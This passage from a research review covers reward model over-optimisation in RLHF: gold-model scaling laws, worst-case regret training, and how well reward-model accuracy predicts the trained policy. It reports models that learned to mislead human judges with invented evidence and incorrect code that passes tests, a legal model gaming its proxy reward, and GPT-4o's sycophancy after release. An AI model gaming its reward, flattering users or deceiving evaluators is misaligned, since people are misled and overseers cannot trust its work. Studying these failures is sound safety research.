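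All the cautious rules rely on the models disagreeing about bad responses. If all ten models overrate a response equally, the variance is zero and none of the rules lowers its score. Hahami and colleagues' work is theoretical, but they cite experiments in which taking the lowest score did worse than averaging when the ensemble was too small or its models too similar.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to methods without a separate reward model. Its method trains several policies, calculates the reward each implies, adjusts the rewards' zero points on each prompt and takes the lowest reward. These rewards all come from the same dataset, so mistakes found throughout its labels would remain.

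### Guarding against the worst regret

Planning for the lowest plausible score can make training too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the worst plausible regret instead. They assume that the absolute errors on all responses to a prompt add up to at most δ, but not that developers know which responses are affected. For a policy that gives response i with probability π_i, the worst-case regret is

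δ + max over i of (r_i − δπ_i) − E_π[r].

The worst case puts the whole error on one response, typically one that scores well but that the policy rarely gives.

Suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. A policy that always gives the top answer has a regret of 1 if the second is really worth 4. Giving the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25% minimises the worst-case regret, reducing it to 0.75. Maximising the worst-case utility would instead mean giving these two answers equally often, even though one scores higher. As δ grows, the policy that minimises worst-case regret moves towards giving every answer equally often.

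During training, the method adds a small bonus to the reward in group relative policy optimisation. The team measured results with a gold reward model, a stronger model used as a proxy for true utility. The policy's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary group relative policy optimisation, 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation and 0.79 for standard worst-case training.

This supports the claim that worst-case training can be too pessimistic, though developers need to know when to stop to get a policy's peak performance. The method also depends on how errors are spread across responses. A fixed limit on total error, δ, suits a reward model that badly overrates a few responses. But if the model gives an extra half point to every response that agrees with the user, the total error grows with the number of such responses. A δ large enough to cover that total would push the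 policy towards choosing at random.

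## Measured gaps between proxy reward and better judgement

Nobody can observe true utility, so researchers measure the proxy gap by comparing a reward model with a standard they have reason to trust more, such as a stronger reward model, an answer key, new votes from people, or a developer's own verdict after release. Each of these standards can also be wrong, so a measured gap shows only how far the reward model is from the standard used.

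A measured gap may not come from noisy feedback, because a reward model trained on flawless labels can still misjudge responses if it has seen too few of them or its network is too small. To show that noisy feedback is responsible, researchers have to change only the errors in the labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* did this by reversing up to 40% of labels, and found that the selected responses won fewer comparisons. Most studies of the gap have a different design.

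### Gold reward models

A gold reward model, the stronger model that stands in for true utility, can label as many pairs and score as many responses as an experiment needs, which would be very expensive with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one to measure how far developers can optimise a proxy reward before responses get worse.

Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation, and scored the results with the gold model.

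The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the rise in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R = d(α − β log d) for proximal policy optimisation.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is not the optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches at n ≈ 1,400. At n = 60,000, the divergence is 10 and the gold score falls to 1.16.

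Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. That test makes the formula more convincing than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

Larger proxies and more data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

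At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold scores than policies trained without one, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The labels in this experiment never contradicted the gold model, so careless or mistaken raters can't explain why the gold score fell. The proxies hadn't learned the gold model's scores well enough from the labels they had. The study shows that over-optimisation can happen without noisy feedback, but it doesn't measure how much worse noise makes it.

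The experiment may also understate the gap between proxy reward and human judgement. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and reward models can inherit biases from the language models they are built on. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment records no gap.

### Later experiments with gold models

The rise and fall also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the formula Gao and colleagues used for proximal policy optimisation and fits it to direct preference optimisation and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may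 have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

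These gains slow sharply as the number of comparisons, M, grows. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If the trend continued, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact form is less certain, because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy. Developers also couldn't use this method to find the best n in practice, because it requires the gold scores.

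The paper derives the trend from a simple model in which the gold scores of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, no method can raise the average gold score by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels carry no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among the compared responses can gain only so much. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger divergence can't raise the limit and may allow the policy to exploit the proxy's errors.

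This study also isolates random labelling error by keeping the same starting weights, pairs and test responses in the version with sampled labels described earlier. In that version, the √(log M) curve explained about 95–96% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with about 99% for the matching proxies trained on labels without errors. The team suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels contain errors. The experiment doesn't cover errors that raters share.

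In a 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues, who developed the method for minimising worst-case regret, found large gaps with newer training algorithms too. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Under proximal policy optimisation, the gold score had risen by 1.20 at its peak, while the proxy score had risen by 2.35. Under group relative policy optimisation, the rises were 1.27 and 2.80. Averaging several reward models, a common remedy, gave a lower gold peak of 0.94 with a proxy rise of 2.55. Both scores start from zero but may have different units, so these differences aren't a precise measure of lost utility.

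A proxy reward can agree closely with better judgement overall and still leave large gaps, because a few scores matter far more than the others. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), when the proxy was inaccurate for the highest-quality responses, win rates looked acceptable at small divergences but collapsed at larger ones. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new feedback on the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

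### Correct answers

On some tasks, researchers can compare people's approval with a known correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions about long passages and for programming problems.

For the questions, a language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained it by proximal policy optimisation against one of two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each output. For the programming problems, 10 experienced student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

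Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more often. The table also shows how often people misjudged outputs and how often they accepted incorrect ones. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
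| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specific reward model, people judged less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that people wrote.

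Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Correctness then improved, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This control shows that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But for the questions, it doesn't separate the effect of the raters' mistakes from that of the reward model's failure to learn their judgements.

The programming experiment isolates one kind of error more cleanly, though the error was simulated. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. People usually judged programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward differs from correctness only because it ignores harder cases, as the human judges tended to do. It has no random labelling errors and uses no network that could generalise badly.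 This is good evidence that a blind spot shared by raters can produce work that looks better without being better. However, the models were small and the judges had strict time limits, so people with more time might do better.

Optimising a proxy can also make correctness much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, so any initial improvement like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments ended very early. This is evidence about optimising a poor proxy rather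 than about human feedback in particular.

Some harmful rewards have little measurable effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a language model for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance, and its accuracy barely changed. Before training, the model had often corrected wrong suggestions, which may have protected it. Sahoo designed the reward by hand, so this result doesn't show what effect rewards learned from human feedback would have.

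### Fresh human votes

Most requests have no answer key, but researchers can ask new people to judge the trained policy. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine public reward models as part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark they introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

The team sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each selected preferred and rejected responses. The team used each model's selections to train a separate copy of Llama by direct preference optimisation. They put the nine copies and three unaltered models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 blind votes. The table shows each copy's Arena score beside its reward model's agreement with people on a separate set of hard prompts.

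| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 59.3% |

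The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so only the top four copies clearly beat the original. Even the best copy would win only about 55% of votes against the original. Several reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave an improvement, but the one with 340 billion did not.

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.7. Of the measures Frick and colleagues tested on human votes, accuracy on individual pairs predicted the Arena scores best. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models barely predicted them. Accuracy predicted best, with a correlation of 0.80, when the team focused on the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

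With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also compared many measures, so the best one's correlation is probably inflated.

These votes are the most direct human evidence on how the choice of reward model affects the trained policy, but they don't isolate the effect of noise in the training labels, because the reward models differed in size, base model and training data. Chatbot Arena votes also measure immediate approval, which Wen and colleagues found can rise without any gain in correctness.

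### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

The link between accuracy and results looks weaker in several reinforcement learning experiments. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues argue that it also matters how far apart a reward model scores the responses the policy is likely to write, which accuracy does not capture. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt.

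If a reward model gives all the likely responses almost the same score, training only weakly favours one over another, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1/(reward variance)^(1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

They tested the idea with ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and an existing dataset, and made a sixth that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but with scores closer together. They then put the scores on a common scale, trained a policy with each reward model, and measured how much the gold reward rose after one pass through the prompts.

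| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

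The negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, which combined perfect accuracy with very low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy isn't always negatively related to results. Their experiment is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy improves, but it doesn't show that inaccurate reward models are safe to optimise for long. ArmoRM supplied all the labels without random errors, so noisy feedback didn't cause the differences. For best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

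Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 existing reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold model. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in gold reward was below 0.4, and negative in some cases. They found similar patterns when they used a GPT model to judge the policies instead.

They explain part of this by showing that some reward errors speed up training. In their simplest model, training raises the log-odds weight of a response at the rate

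(its probability) × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre response's weight grows at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.016 for the best one. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 too, only the best response's weight grows.

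Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a more lenient measure of accuracy. It doesn't count a ranking mistake if the reward model scores the worse responses below the policy's current average, because training won't make those responses more common. This measure usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Both experiments depend on ArmoRM, an imperfect stand-in for people. In Frick and colleagues' data, it agreed with 60.6% of human votes on hard prompts, while a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably judges by length, agreed with 59.8%. ArmoRM was much better than the baseline at ranking whole language models, where its rank correlation with people's ranking was 0.89 and the baseline's was 0.34. But in Leng and colleagues' tests, ArmoRM strongly favoured answers with randomly added statements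 of high confidence. A policy that only learned to sound more confident could therefore appear to have gained true utility.

Other studies found a positive link between reward model accuracy and policy quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues compared reward models that differed mainly in how many labels the team had flipped, and the more accurate ones tended to produce better policies. That comparison comes closer than the others to isolating label noise, although it used another learned reward model in place of true utility. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark, which tests six dimensions of preference separately, correlate strongly with the quality of the trained language models.

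These results don't necessarily conflict. Accuracy may be a better guide when reward models are otherwise alike than when they also differ in reward variance or in where they make mistakes. Razin and colleagues also found that the reward model that gave the largest gold gain differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all language models.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

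Developers sometimes discover a gap only after release. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

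A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

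OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It later said that going ahead was the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on similar signals, including thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour it. OpenAI's own judgement of how the model should behave, informed by the reaction after release, revealed the gap. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

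This is strong evidence that a major developer's checks can miss a serious gap, but weaker evidence about what caused it. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. If user feedback was responsible, the cause was more likely a shared preference for agreement than random error, because accidental ratings would largely average out across so many users.

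OpenAI has since described another case in *Where the goblins came from*. Its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced this partly to a reward that favoured words for such creatures, which it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and the habit increased again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This account links an unwanted behaviour to a specific reward signal more directly than the sycophancy report does, but it doesn't show that errors by human raters produced that signal.
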